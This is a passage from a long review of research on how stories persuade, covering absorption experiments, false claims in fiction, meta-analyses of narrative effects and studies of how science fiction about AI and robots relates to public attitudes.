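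Of the four experiments, this one gives the best evidence that absorption changes beliefs, because readers were randomly assigned to hunt for words. But those who did also took in less of the story. They missed an average of 0.51 of five recall questions, against 0.11 for ordinary readers, and mentioned fewer plot elements when they listed their thoughts. The difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for recall errors (p = 0.10), though it remained so when they adjusted for the listed thoughts instead (p = 0.04). Some of the effect may therefore come from shallower reading rather than weaker absorption. The experiment also only lowered absorption, as none of Green and Brock's instructions reliably raised it above the level the story produced by itself.

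### Catching an objection

An experiment could show conclusively that absorption in a story changes beliefs without showing whether it does so by reducing counterarguing. To test that, researchers also have to measure people's objections, and every method of measuring them misses something.

The traditional method is thought listing, in which people write down all the thoughts they had while reading and coders sort them into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. It works for an essay proposing compulsory final exams, because readers write things like "Senior exams are a bad idea". Readers of the story "Murder at the Mall" wrote "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", and Green and Brock could not code such remarks as supporting or opposing the supervision of psychiatric patients. A reader who lists no objections may have had none, or may have had some and written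 about her feelings instead. People also list their thoughts after reading, when they may have forgotten a passing doubt.

In the second experiment, Green and Brock therefore used a different task, telling students that authors sometimes leave clues when they are being untruthful, much as Pinocchio's nose grew when he lied. They asked the students to go back through the story and circle anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.1 passages, totaling 6.7 lines of text, while the less absorbed half circled an average of 10.5 passages, totaling 17.2 lines.

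That difference is large, and it fits the idea that absorption lowers scrutiny. But it is a correlation, and the effect could easily run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to stay absorbed. The randomly assigned instructions made no reliable difference to the number of circles, though they had hardly changed absorption either. The students circled false notes only when asked to at the very end of the session, so the task measures how many faults people can find when they look for them, not how many they noticed while reading. It also doesn't measure whether they accepted the story's lesson. Someone could find every sentence about Katie believable and still reject the idea that one murder is a reason to confine psychiatric patients.

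On self-report scales, people rate how much they argued with the story or looked for flaws in it. These scales are quick and can cover the story's lesson as well as its details. But they depend on people noticing and remembering their own doubts, and a reader who rates herself as both deeply absorbed and uncritical may give both ratings only because she liked the story.

The scales also don't separate absorption from objection cleanly. One item on the transportation scale reads "I found myself thinking of ways the narrative could have turned out differently". A reader of the dark sketch who wonders why the hospital didn't send a helicopter would score higher on absorption for that thought, although it could equally be the start of an objection. Researchers have used these measures loosely. For example, *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012),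 a review, puts thought listing, false-note circling and agreement with true or false statements into a single category called "cognitive response". The category combines signs that people resisted a story with signs that they believed it, so we can't learn much about resistance from its average relation to absorption.

### The same text as fact, fiction or dream

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group that it was a physician's dream. The label did not change absorption in any of the four experiments, and with all readers included it did not reliably change beliefs. It should have mattered if readers turned on their scrutiny according to what kind of text they thought they were reading.

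About a third of readers in the first and third experiments, and slightly more in the second, misidentified whether the story had been labelled fact or fiction, or said they didn't know. The label had inconsistent effects on readers who identified it correctly. Those given the "fiction" label thought violence more likely in the first experiment, but in the second, those given the "fact" label were more influenced by the story on two measures. In the fourth experiment, Green and Brock had students circle the source before reading and then told them the correct answer. Only 11 of 165 got it wrong afterwards, and the label still made no difference.

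The fourth result is the most convincing, but it doesn't show that fact and fiction persuade equally. The story moved its readers about 0.4 standard deviations away from the students who hadn't read it. If calling the story fiction halved this effect, an experiment with about 80 readers per label would miss the difference about three times in four. The result therefore makes a large effect of the label unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

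Later researchers used much larger samples or a different medium. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) had 1,742 people read a short story online, introduced as based on either true or fictional events. They found no difference in how people read it, though this result doesn't cover what people believed afterwards. In a randomised trial, *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, people watched the same filmed interview with a man who had broken a moral code, believing it to be either real or fictional. Both groups were equally absorbed, but those who thought it was fiction were more willing to identify and sympathise with the man, without necessarily approving of what he had done. A label could therefore affect value judgments without changing absorption. For example, an audience might be more forgiving of the owners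 who close Harbour's maternity ward in a film than of owners who did the same in a documentary.

### False claims inside stories

"Murder at the Mall" implies beliefs that are hard to call true or false. Other researchers have put plainly false claims in stories, so that a reader who accepts one is clearly mistaken. The psychologists Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice wrote "The Kidnapping" for this purpose. In the story, a radical political group seizes a student called Brad, in what turns out to be a prank by his family and friends. The characters also discuss everyday topics and say, for instance, that most mental illness is contagious or that brushing is bad for the teeth.

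In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis reported that such stories made students more inclined to accept the false claims, but only when the story took place at another university. Students reading about their own campus seemed to resist, which suggested that people scrutinise fiction when it involves something they know. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) ran three exact replications in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*. Each time, readers became more willing to accept the characters' claims, and setting the story on their own campus did not reduce the effect. These results suggest that moving the dark sketch to the reader's own town wouldn't make her more critical of it.

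A second group of experiments uses general knowledge questions to test what people learn from stories. A character might mention wanting to cross the Atlantic, "the world's largest ocean", and the reader later has to name the largest ocean. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, found that students used the stories to answer such questions whether the stories were right or wrong, and did so more after reading them repeatedly. The students knew they were drawing on the stories. Yet reading also made them more likely to believe they had already known the answers, even when these were errors that people rarely make without reading the stories. Someone who picks up a claim about AI from a novel may likewise believe they knew it before reading the book.

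Already knowing the facts does not seem to protect readers much. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people answered general knowledge questions before reading stories that contained false claims. The claims later affected their answers as much on facts they had already known as on facts they had not, even when they had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. Marsh and Yang (2017) describe how people monitor only superficially what they hear and read in general, not just fiction, and miss errors that are close enough to the truth.

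The most direct test goes against the idea that readers pick up errors from stories because they are absorbed in them. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015) reports two experiments that presented the same kind of false references either in a coherent story or in a list of sentences. Readers found the story more engaging, yet they picked up more errors from the list. The proposed reason is that readers of a story concentrate on how its events connect and pay less attention to peripheral details. A further result supports this: having to fill in missing letters while reading led people to learn more errors from the story but made no difference with the list.

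Filling in missing letters, like the word-hunt in Green and Brock's fourth experiment, draws attention to the surface of the text. But the word-hunt made readers agree less with what a story implied, while the missing letters made them learn more of the false facts it mentioned in passing. Learning an incidental fact and accepting a story's message therefore seem to be different processes. If the dark sketch mentioned in passing that hospitals already let AI systems prescribe without a doctor, an engrossed reader might be less likely to retain that claim than someone proofreading, but more likely to conclude that councils can't control such systems. Experiments on planted facts give little support to the idea that absorption makes people accept a story's message uncritically.

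### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, predicted that forgetting would strengthen a story's influence rather than undo it. Readers may discount a claim at first because they remember that it came from fiction. If they forget the source sooner than the claim, the claim will gain influence. Psychologists call this delayed increase a sleeper effect.

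The researchers moved "The Kidnapping" to Heidelberg and added a love story. Its readers each encountered eight true and eight false claims. Of 81 participants at the University of Cologne, 58 read one of two versions of the story, and the claims that were true in one version were false in the other. The remaining 23 read an unrelated story of about the same length. Half the participants, chosen at random, rated their agreement with the claims on nine-point scales immediately, and the other half did so two weeks later. All 81 returned for the second session.

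People who read the false claims endorsed the corresponding truths less than people who read the unrelated story, by 0.34 points immediately after reading and by 0.61 points in the group tested two weeks later. True claims made no reliable difference at either time, probably because most people already accepted them. Appel and Richter also found that false claims initially made people somewhat less certain of their answers. This effect had nearly disappeared in the delayed group, but the change over time could have been due to chance.

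The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the title suggests. The supporting statistical test measures the gap between true and false claims, which widened from 0.34 to 0.76 points, partly because the true claims rose by 0.15. For the false claims alone, the increase of 0.27 points has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could well have produced it. The experiment does show that the effect of false claims was still present after two weeks, which is longer than theories of shallow persuasion would predict. It provides no evidence about the cause, and Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test whether absorption produced the effect, or whether readers had at first doubted the claims because they came from fiction and then forgotten that reason for doubt.

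Other delayed results are mixed. *Our House of Cards*, a conference paper on fiction and political beliefs, cites a 2011 experiment by Jensen and colleagues as further evidence that effects can grow. Marsh and colleagues retested their readers after a week and found that the stories had the strongest effects on items that had already appeared in the first test. Answering a question may fix a story's claim in memory. The delayed group in Cologne had not taken an earlier test, so such rehearsal can't explain its result.

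### Warning readers

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested whether encouraging readers to be critical would stop them from learning errors from stories. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. Simplifying the text to a twelve-year-old's reading level, so that readers had more attention for checking, didn't help either. Having readers press a key whenever they detected an error reduced the number of errors they repeated later but did not eliminate them. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments, readers still repeated about 5% of the errors they had acknowledged while reading.

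These results suggest that people can check fiction but don't unless something keeps prompting them. A single notice at the start of a film, or a line saying that a scenario is not a forecast, is more like the warning that failed than the repeated prompting that worked.

Correcting a story afterwards can also fail to undo its influence. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, presented stories as factual, then revealed that they were false, and found that readers kept the beliefs the stories had given them. They suggest that people may want to correct for a story's influence without being able to. Some of the persistence could also be reasonable, because learning that a particular murder never happened removes one piece of evidence that malls are dangerous without showing that they are safe.

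More detailed warnings have worked better outside fiction. Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened or refuted form of a false claim so that they can resist the real one. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes an experiment by Tay and colleagues with invented misinformation about fair trade. Refuting the claims reduced their influence whether the refutation came before or after the misinformation, but it worked better after. The effects on behavior were small or unreliable. Refutations may succeed more often than general warnings because they give people a reason to disbelieve a specific claim. But the experiment didn't use an absorbing story, so it can't show whether a refutation given before a two-hour film would still work by the end.

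### Separating fewer objections from other causes

The experiments show that readers take beliefs from stories they know are invented, and that they seldom check a story's facts without repeated prompting. Green and Brock's fourth experiment adds good, though not conclusive, evidence that reducing absorption reduces agreement. But they report counts of false notes, their measure of readers' objections, only for the second experiment, where the instructions did not reliably change absorption and the differences in it came from the readers themselves.

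Other causes would produce the same pattern of beliefs. Absorbed readers liked Katie, Joan, the boy and the dog more, and may have adopted views out of sympathy with them, though Green and Brock found hardly any sign that liking the characters accounted for the changes in belief. Vivid images may also make an event seem more likely without suppressing objections. The second experiment had too few readers to test whether false notes accounted for the changes in belief.

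An experiment could separate these causes by varying absorption and scrutiny independently. Half the readers would hunt for difficult words and half would read normally. Some readers in each half would also stop after every page to write down one reason the story might mislead them. If normal readers agree more only because they raise fewer objections, the gap of a third of a standard deviation should mostly close among readers who write down objections. If it doesn't, sympathy or imagery is probably responsible, and telling audiences to think critically would do little to reduce the gap.

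Readers of stories about AI would need a different prompt from the one that worked for Marsh and Fazio. Their readers could press a key when they saw an error because the errors concerned known facts, such as the name of the largest ocean. Nobody can look up whether a town council will still be able to check an AI system in 2041, so a reader of the dark sketch would have to notice that the story assumes an answer and ask what would make that answer true.

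## How large and lasting the effects are across many experiments

Green and Brock tested two stories on students at one university. For a more general answer, researchers pool many experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes and gives more weight to the precise ones. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) reviews 17 meta-analyses on the subject published between 1997 and 2023. *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) has since pooled a larger set of randomised experiments, with 377 findings from 77 experimental comparisons and 24,380 people. The stories were all on film, television, radio or podcasts, and the paper's appendix lists, among others, a Rwandan radio drama about ethnic reconciliation, an episode of the comedy *30 Rock* about climate change and a soap opera about HIV.

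In 63 of the comparisons, the control group saw nothing or something unrelated. In the other 14, it received a non-narrative message with equivalent content, such as an interview with a doctor instead of a drama about a patient. The table gives the average effect for each kind of comparison in SD, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, so if it includes zero, there may be no effect.

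| Outcome | Story against nothing or something unrelated | Story against a non-narrative message with equivalent content |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) | 0.23 (−0.13 to 0.60) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.40) | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Intentions | 0.30 (0.11 to 0.48) | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 (0.01 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
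| Priorities | 0.16 (−0.13 to 0.46) | no studies |
| Social norms | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.30) | 0.08 (−1.86 to 2.01) |

### Stories against no story

The first column shows that stories change minds, but only slightly. In the earlier example of the dark town, an effect of 0.24 SD would be a shift of 6 points.

The outcome closest to a judgment about what to aim for is priorities, meaning how important people think an issue is. A film about AI could make a viewer want the government to deal with the danger first without changing her estimate of that danger. But only four studies measured priorities, and their average effect could be zero. Intentions are a poor substitute because in these experiments they are mostly about the viewer's own behavior, such as getting screened for cancer.

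One of Rahmani and colleagues' coding rules probably raises the averages a little. They counted a result as positive when it went in the direction the story favoured. Where theory gave no clear direction, or the original researchers had not predicted one, they recorded the size of the difference and ignored its sign. In those cases a chance difference of −0.1 becomes +0.1, so chance differences no longer cancel out.

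An earlier meta-analysis, Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016), found somewhat larger effects. Its correlations convert to about 0.35 SD for beliefs, 0.39 for attitudes, 0.35 for intentions and 0.47 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five studies. The results for beliefs and attitudes draw on about 7,000 people. Most of the field experiments from Africa and Asia came later, and field experiments tend to find smaller effects, so the change in the mix of studies may explain part of the difference.

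The choice of control group matters even more. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 controlled studies of health entertainment for adults. The effect was 0.60 SD in studies with passive control groups, which typically receive nothing, and 0.19 SD in studies with active ones, which receive some other material. Some of the apparent effect of a story may therefore come from receiving any message on the subject, or from taking part in a study.

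Whether a story was designed to persuade made no detectable difference to its effect. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.23 SD for dramas that governments, charities or researchers had commissioned to change minds, and 0.24 SD for films and programmes made mainly to entertain. The comparison is imperfect because researchers more often tested the commissioned dramas in the field and the commercial ones in the laboratory, and the topics hardly overlapped. Still, nothing in these data suggests that a thriller about AI would influence viewers less because it was made to entertain.

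### How long the change lasts

Rahmani and colleagues compared results collected immediately with results collected more than a day later, in practice one week to two years. The average effect was 0.27 SD immediately and 0.20 SD later, and the difference could be due to chance. Doré and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 0.32 SD just after exposure and 0.23 SD at follow-up, although the interval around the follow-up estimate only just excludes zero.

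The immediate and delayed averages come largely from different experiments, with different stories and settings, so comparing them doesn't show that the effects hardly fade. None of the online experiments, for example, measured delayed effects. Studies that question people both soon after the story and again much later are more informative. Rahmani and colleagues report that almost all of these show a decline, even where some effect remains after more than a year. The growth over time that Appel and Richter predicted therefore doesn't seem typical.

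In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) examined whether a story keeps its advantage over a plain message. They pooled 14 studies that compared the two both immediately and after delays of 1 to 180 days. The story's advantage was 0.14 SD at first and 0.16 SD later. This advantage can stay the same while both effects fade. If the story's effect fell from 0.40 to 0.20 SD and the plain message's from 0.26 to 0.06, the gap would still be 0.14.

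It is also doubtful that the advantage holds steady over time. Oschatz and Marker tested whether it depended on the length of the delay and found that it shrank by 0.002 SD per day. They describe this as close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12 SD, which is most of the advantage they measured.

### In the laboratory and in the field

In the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.32 SD in the laboratory, 0.28 online and 0.11 in the field. The interval for field experiments runs from −0.08 to 0.30, so on these data alone the average field effect could be zero. On the scale for the dark town, the shift would be about 3 points in the field and 8 in the laboratory. The effect may be smaller in the field because people at home can talk through a film, look at their phones or switch it off, while students in a laboratory have to watch it.

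Field experiments give viewers more freedom to look away than laboratory ones do, but they also often have different topics and audiences and measure results later. Few laboratory studies resemble the field experiment in which researchers inserted short scenes about violence against women, abortion stigma or absent teachers into film screenings in rural Uganda. Work by Wilke, Green and Tan, cited by Rahmani and colleagues, provides better evidence because it compares the same message in both kinds of setting. The message had a stronger effect in a laboratory-like setting than in the field.

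Other meta-analyses partly agree. Oschatz and Marker found that the delayed advantage of stories over plain messages was 0.36 SD in the laboratory and 0.11 SD in the field, though only four of their studies took place in a laboratory. Doré and colleagues point to an older review by Shen and Han in which field studies had the larger effects. Most studies in that review were observational, so people who already agreed with a programme may have been more likely to watch it. Doré and colleagues also suggest that effects could really be stronger in the field, because viewers may lose themselves in a drama more easily at home than under observation. The randomised evidence tends to show larger effects in the laboratory, and it is the safer guide to a film's effect on its viewers.

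### Stories against plain argument

Comparing a story with no message shows that the story had an effect, but not whether a lecture with the same content would have worked as well. In the experiments behind the table's second column, researchers tried to hold the content constant. Kreuter and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned 489 African American women to watch either *Living Proof*, in which breast cancer survivors tell their stories, or *Facts for Life*, which presents the same information as exposition.

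Across the 14 comparisons of stories with plain messages, Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference, but the interval is too wide to show that the two formats are equally effective. It runs from a small advantage for plain messages to a 0.60 SD advantage for stories, which would be larger than the whole effect of a typical story. There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests, because two papers in the appendix describe the same 774 women in Los Angeles and the same pair of 11-minute films.

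Meta-analyses that include print give more precise estimates. The advantage of 0.14 SD in Oschatz and Marker's pool is statistically significant. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Shen, Sheer and Li, covered 25 studies with 9,330 people and found an advantage of about 0.13 SD. Both figures fall well within the wide interval reported by Rahmani and colleagues, who also used a statistical method that is more cautious when studies are few. Oschatz and Marker acknowledge that some methodologists recommend that kind of method for pools as small as theirs, so their own interval may be too narrow.

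The small average advantage of stories is of limited use to anyone choosing between a story and an argument, because it varies so much from case to case. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed the data of Shen, Sheer and Li and calculated a prediction interval, which estimates where the result of the next similar study will fall. The interval runs from −0.22 to 0.49 when converted to SD, which implies that the message without a story would do better in roughly one case in five. They made the same calculation for 29 other choices in writing messages. Strong arguments beat weak ones by the equivalent of 0.39 SD, and more evidence beat less by 0.46 SD, both about three times the average advantage of telling a story.

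The format may also matter more for some judgments than for others. Neither Oschatz and Marker nor Rahmani and colleagues found that stories did better than plain messages at changing beliefs, which would include judgments of likelihood. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Zebregs and colleagues, also found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while individual stories had more influence on intentions. They suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, and intentions more on feeling. But Doré and colleagues found nearly identical effects on attitudes and intentions, which casts doubt on that explanation, although their studies concerned popular entertainment rather than short written testimonies.

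Environmental messages are closer to AI than cancer screening is, since many concern large risks that lie partly in the future. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that narrative evidence raised both people's perception of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on how the statistics were presented. Perceived risk can combine how likely a harm seems with how bad it would be, so this result doesn't settle whether a story about a distant danger changes how likely people think it is.

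If a plain argument moves people nearly as much as a story, stories may have more influence because they reach more people. Suppose a film and a briefing paper each raise people's estimate of how likely the dark town is by 6 points. An experimenter who shows each to 200 people would find no difference between them. But if 5 million people in a country of 50 million see the film and 50,000 read the paper, the film raises the national average by 0.6 points and the paper by 0.006.

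Rahmani and colleagues consider this a real possibility but could not test it, because no study in the pool compared the two formats while also letting people decide whether to watch. Viewers in several of the studies did enjoy the story more than the plain version. A film may draw viewers who would never open a briefing on AI. Or it may mostly draw people who already like or fear AI, in which case it would reach many people but change the views of fewer.

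The comparison also means that a shift in opinion does not prove a reader stopped thinking critically. A reader who moves 6 points after the dark sketch of Harbour might have moved as far after a dry report with the same content. In practice, films and reports about AI seldom have the same content, because filmmakers choose events for their drama. An experiment that holds content constant removes this difference.

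### Resistance and absorption in the pooled data

Pooled results support part of the theory that stories lower scrutiny. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined nine experiments that compared stories with non-narrative messages and found that people resisted the stories 0.21 SD less. In another 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less (r = −0.13).

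Van Laer and colleagues found stronger relations in their pool of 76 articles, where absorption correlated at −0.20 with critical thoughts, 0.26 with beliefs, 0.31 with intentions and 0.44 with attitudes. The last figure compares more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones, who may have differed in other ways too, so it isn't directly comparable with the much smaller figures in the table. They also corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which makes correlations larger. For a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, for example, the correction raises a correlation of 0.39 to 0.44.

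Researchers have attributed little of a story's persuasive advantage over a plain message to absorption in the story. Oschatz and Marker estimated that absorption accounted for about 0.01 SD of a total advantage of 0.14 SD immediately after exposure, and they found no reliable contribution later. Only seven of their studies had measured any kind of involvement in the story, too few to rule out a larger role. *Present, empathetic, and persuaded*, a meta-analysis of stories in more and less immersive settings, found that the more immersive settings made stories slightly more persuasive, but the four studies that measured absorption showed no significant increase in it. Stories meet with less resistance and persuade a little more, but the evidence that the lower resistance causes the extra persuasion is weak.

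### Gaps in the pool

Rahmani and colleagues searched for studies from 2009 to 2020, so their 2025 paper includes no experiments from the years when chatbots became common. Their search terms, such as "edutainment" and "narrative persuasion", favour studies of campaigns and could miss studies of science fiction films if those studies used other terms. They also left out written stories. Many AI scenarios are texts, and the evidence on print is inconsistent. Shen, Sheer and Li found a significant advantage for stories in audio and video but not in print. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. In Oschatz and Marker's pool, print did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

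Of the 63 main comparisons, 28 concern health and 22 concern stigma against groups such as migrants or people with mental illness. Effects on prejudice were somewhat larger than those on other subjects. Very few of the stories show an imagined future. The exceptions include the *Hunger Games* and *Divergent* films and *Hell*, a German film set after a climate catastrophe.

The average effect across many studies can depend heavily on one experiment. Bekalu and colleagues showed 627 people either clips from *Contagion*, a 2011 film about a deadly pandemic, or an informational message about influenza, and the clips did worse. When Doré and colleagues included this experiment, the average effect of health entertainment just after exposure was 0.16 SD and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they excluded it as an outlier, the average doubled to 0.32 SD and became statistically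 significant. Results also varied widely among the other studies they included, so neither average reliably predicts the effect of a new film.

Averages can also be too high because journals prefer striking results. That preference should make small published studies show larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Rahmani and colleagues, who searched for unpublished dissertations as well as articles, found no such pattern. But they did not register their plan in advance, and the test can't detect whether researchers measured several outcomes and reported only the successful ones. Doré and colleagues found a lopsided pattern, which they regard as a sign of possible publication bias. But more of their studies fell below the average than above it, which is not what one would expect if weak results had gone unpublished.

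Rahmani and colleagues note that the experiments contain few examples of stories that changed people's broad values. For choosing long-term goals, this is the most important gap in the evidence. Most of the attitudes that changed were about the particular issue in the story. A film about Harbour might therefore change what viewers think of AI-run clinics without changing how much they value human control over machines in general.

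## Fiction about robots and dark futures: experiments and surveys of viewers

Few of the pooled experiments used stories about an imagined future, but people often claim that films of this kind make the public fear AI. Several researchers have tested parts of this claim. Most of them measured attitudes before 2025, and some did so before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the best-known AIs were voice assistants such as Siri. The levels of support and fear they recorded are out of date. Their results can still show how fiction relates to attitudes, although that relation may have changed too.

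### Labels, reminders and images

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, call the weapons "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using popular culture to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment published in 2018, which they describe in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular films and series from a list they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they judged the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

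Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed when they had answered the film questions first, but this held only for the most avid viewers. Carpenter had similarly reported in an earlier blog post that support for a campaign to ban the weapons did not depend on whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She concluded that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had.

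The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not how many films anyone had seen, so the effect of the reminder is better evidence than the difference between avid viewers and everyone else. The reminder's effect suggests that avid viewers draw on films when films are fresh in their minds. It doesn't show that they got their opinions from films, and it comes from a small part of the sample, where chance differences are larger. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

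Pictures from films had a similarly limited effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI in March 2020 and randomly varied which texts and images they saw. People saw a hopeful text, a dark one, both or neither. The hopeful text said that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the dark one said that it "could spell the end of humanity". People also saw images of voice assistants, friendly household robots or menacing AIs from films, or no images at all. The menacing AIs were Ultron, from an *Avengers* film, and a *Terminator* robot with the logo of Skynet, the system that tries to wipe out humanity in that series.

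Respondents then rated their support for developing AI, for funding research on it and for banning it. The researchers combined these ratings into a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour). Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful text, 2.41 after the dark one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful and dark texts was statistically significant, and it was small (0.17 SD). The images made no significant difference on their own.

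Some combinations of text and image affected support. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the dark text with the film AIs. This gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With about 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 0.3 points apart. In the researchers' test, the effect of the combinations was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in support.

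A picture of the Terminator reminds people of the film but doesn't tell them its story. If many people already think of the film when they hear "artificial intelligence", the picture adds nothing. An experiment like this one would then find no effect, even if the film had shaped their views years earlier.

### Reading or watching the story

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, which portrays societies much worse than the reader's own. In the first, some people read a short passage from a dystopian novel and watched scenes from the film based on it, while others saw no media. Jones and Paris write in Good Authority that the first group was more likely to say that violent protest and armed rebellion could be justifiable, and to agree that violence is sometimes necessary to obtain justice.

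All three experiments gave evidence that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence for the common belief that such stories reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it. A survey of trust alone would therefore have missed the change in what people considered acceptable. Similarly, a researcher studying a film in which townspeople storm Harbour's data centre should ask viewers whether they approve of such attacks, as well as whether they fear AI.

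The best test of a complete film about a robot used a film with a friendly robot. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robots and is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

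Students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a service robot could do for elderly people, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.97 points two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher later, and either difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the data are compatible with an immediate effect on willingness anywhere from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

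Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robot tended to think it suited their principles, and those who thought so were more willing to use one. But the experiment randomized only which film each student saw, so the later links are correlations. A student who already liked robots could have scored high on all three measures. If the indirect effect is real, something else must have offset it. The researchers suggest that a clearer picture of the robot may also have put some viewers off.

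Absorption explained none of these results, since both films absorbed their viewers equally and the more absorbed students did not respond differently than the others. The researchers acknowledge that a film about dangerous technology could have had a more negative effect.

An unfamiliar setting may weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues cite experiments by Rapp and others in which readers used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from more ordinary stories. A setting far from everyday life may help people keep a story separate from what they know. If so, a film about a robot uprising could have weaker effects than a story about a murder in an Ohio mall.

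### Years of viewing

Even if one film has little effect on viewers, hundreds might have a large one. According to cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, long exposure to the same patterns on television gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. The original theory concerned television as a whole, but later versions focus on particular genres, because someone who watches mostly science fiction sees different patterns from someone who watches mostly crime dramas. If science fiction usually shows AI as a threat, the theory predicts that its regular viewers will be more afraid of AI than other people.

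Researchers can't assign people to watch 20 years of films, so they test this prediction with surveys. That autumn, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of the Americans who had taken part in the experiment with texts and images, and reported the results in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022). How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor the change in their support by autumn, after adjustment for age, education, politics and other differences. The number of hours they watched television made no difference either, which counts against the original version of cultivation theory. People who followed technology news became more favourable towards AI.

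Watching science fiction was related to attitudes only in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, predicted support in the autumn was 2.89 for frequent viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for those who seldom watched it. But among frequent viewers, predicted support was lower for those who discussed technology nearly every day (1.77) than for those who seldom discussed it (2.65).

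Brewer and colleagues suggest an explanation for each pattern. News stories at the time presented AI as progress more often than as a danger (55% to 33%), which may have made friendly fictional AIs seem more realistic. People may have talked more about the menacing ones because they are more dramatic, but the survey didn't record what anyone said, so this second explanation is a guess. Together, the combinations raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained from 48.5% to only 49.3%. They also roughly cancel out. According to the published coefficients, someone who watches science fiction, follows technology news and discusses technology nearly every day would score within about 0.1 points of someone who seldom does any of them.

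Science fiction viewers can also be more favourable to a technology than other people are. A February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults measured support for two technologies that exist mainly in fiction: uploading a human mind to a computer, and terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was 0.31 points higher for mind uploading and 0.16 points higher for terraforming with each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing. Yet the series *Black Mirror* had shown uploaded minds as prisoners and victims of torture.

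In the same survey, people who said science fiction absorbed them more also thought both technologies more likely. But the researchers gave anyone who seldom watched it an absorption score of zero, so part of the apparent effect of absorption may come from other differences between people who seldom watch science fiction and everyone else.

### Why fans of dark stories might welcome the technology

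Autonomous weapons were the only subject on which the surveys found the most fear among the most frequent viewers of dark stories, the pattern we would expect if such stories make people afraid of technology. Frequent viewers were no more hostile to AI in general than others were, and those who followed technology news were more favourable.

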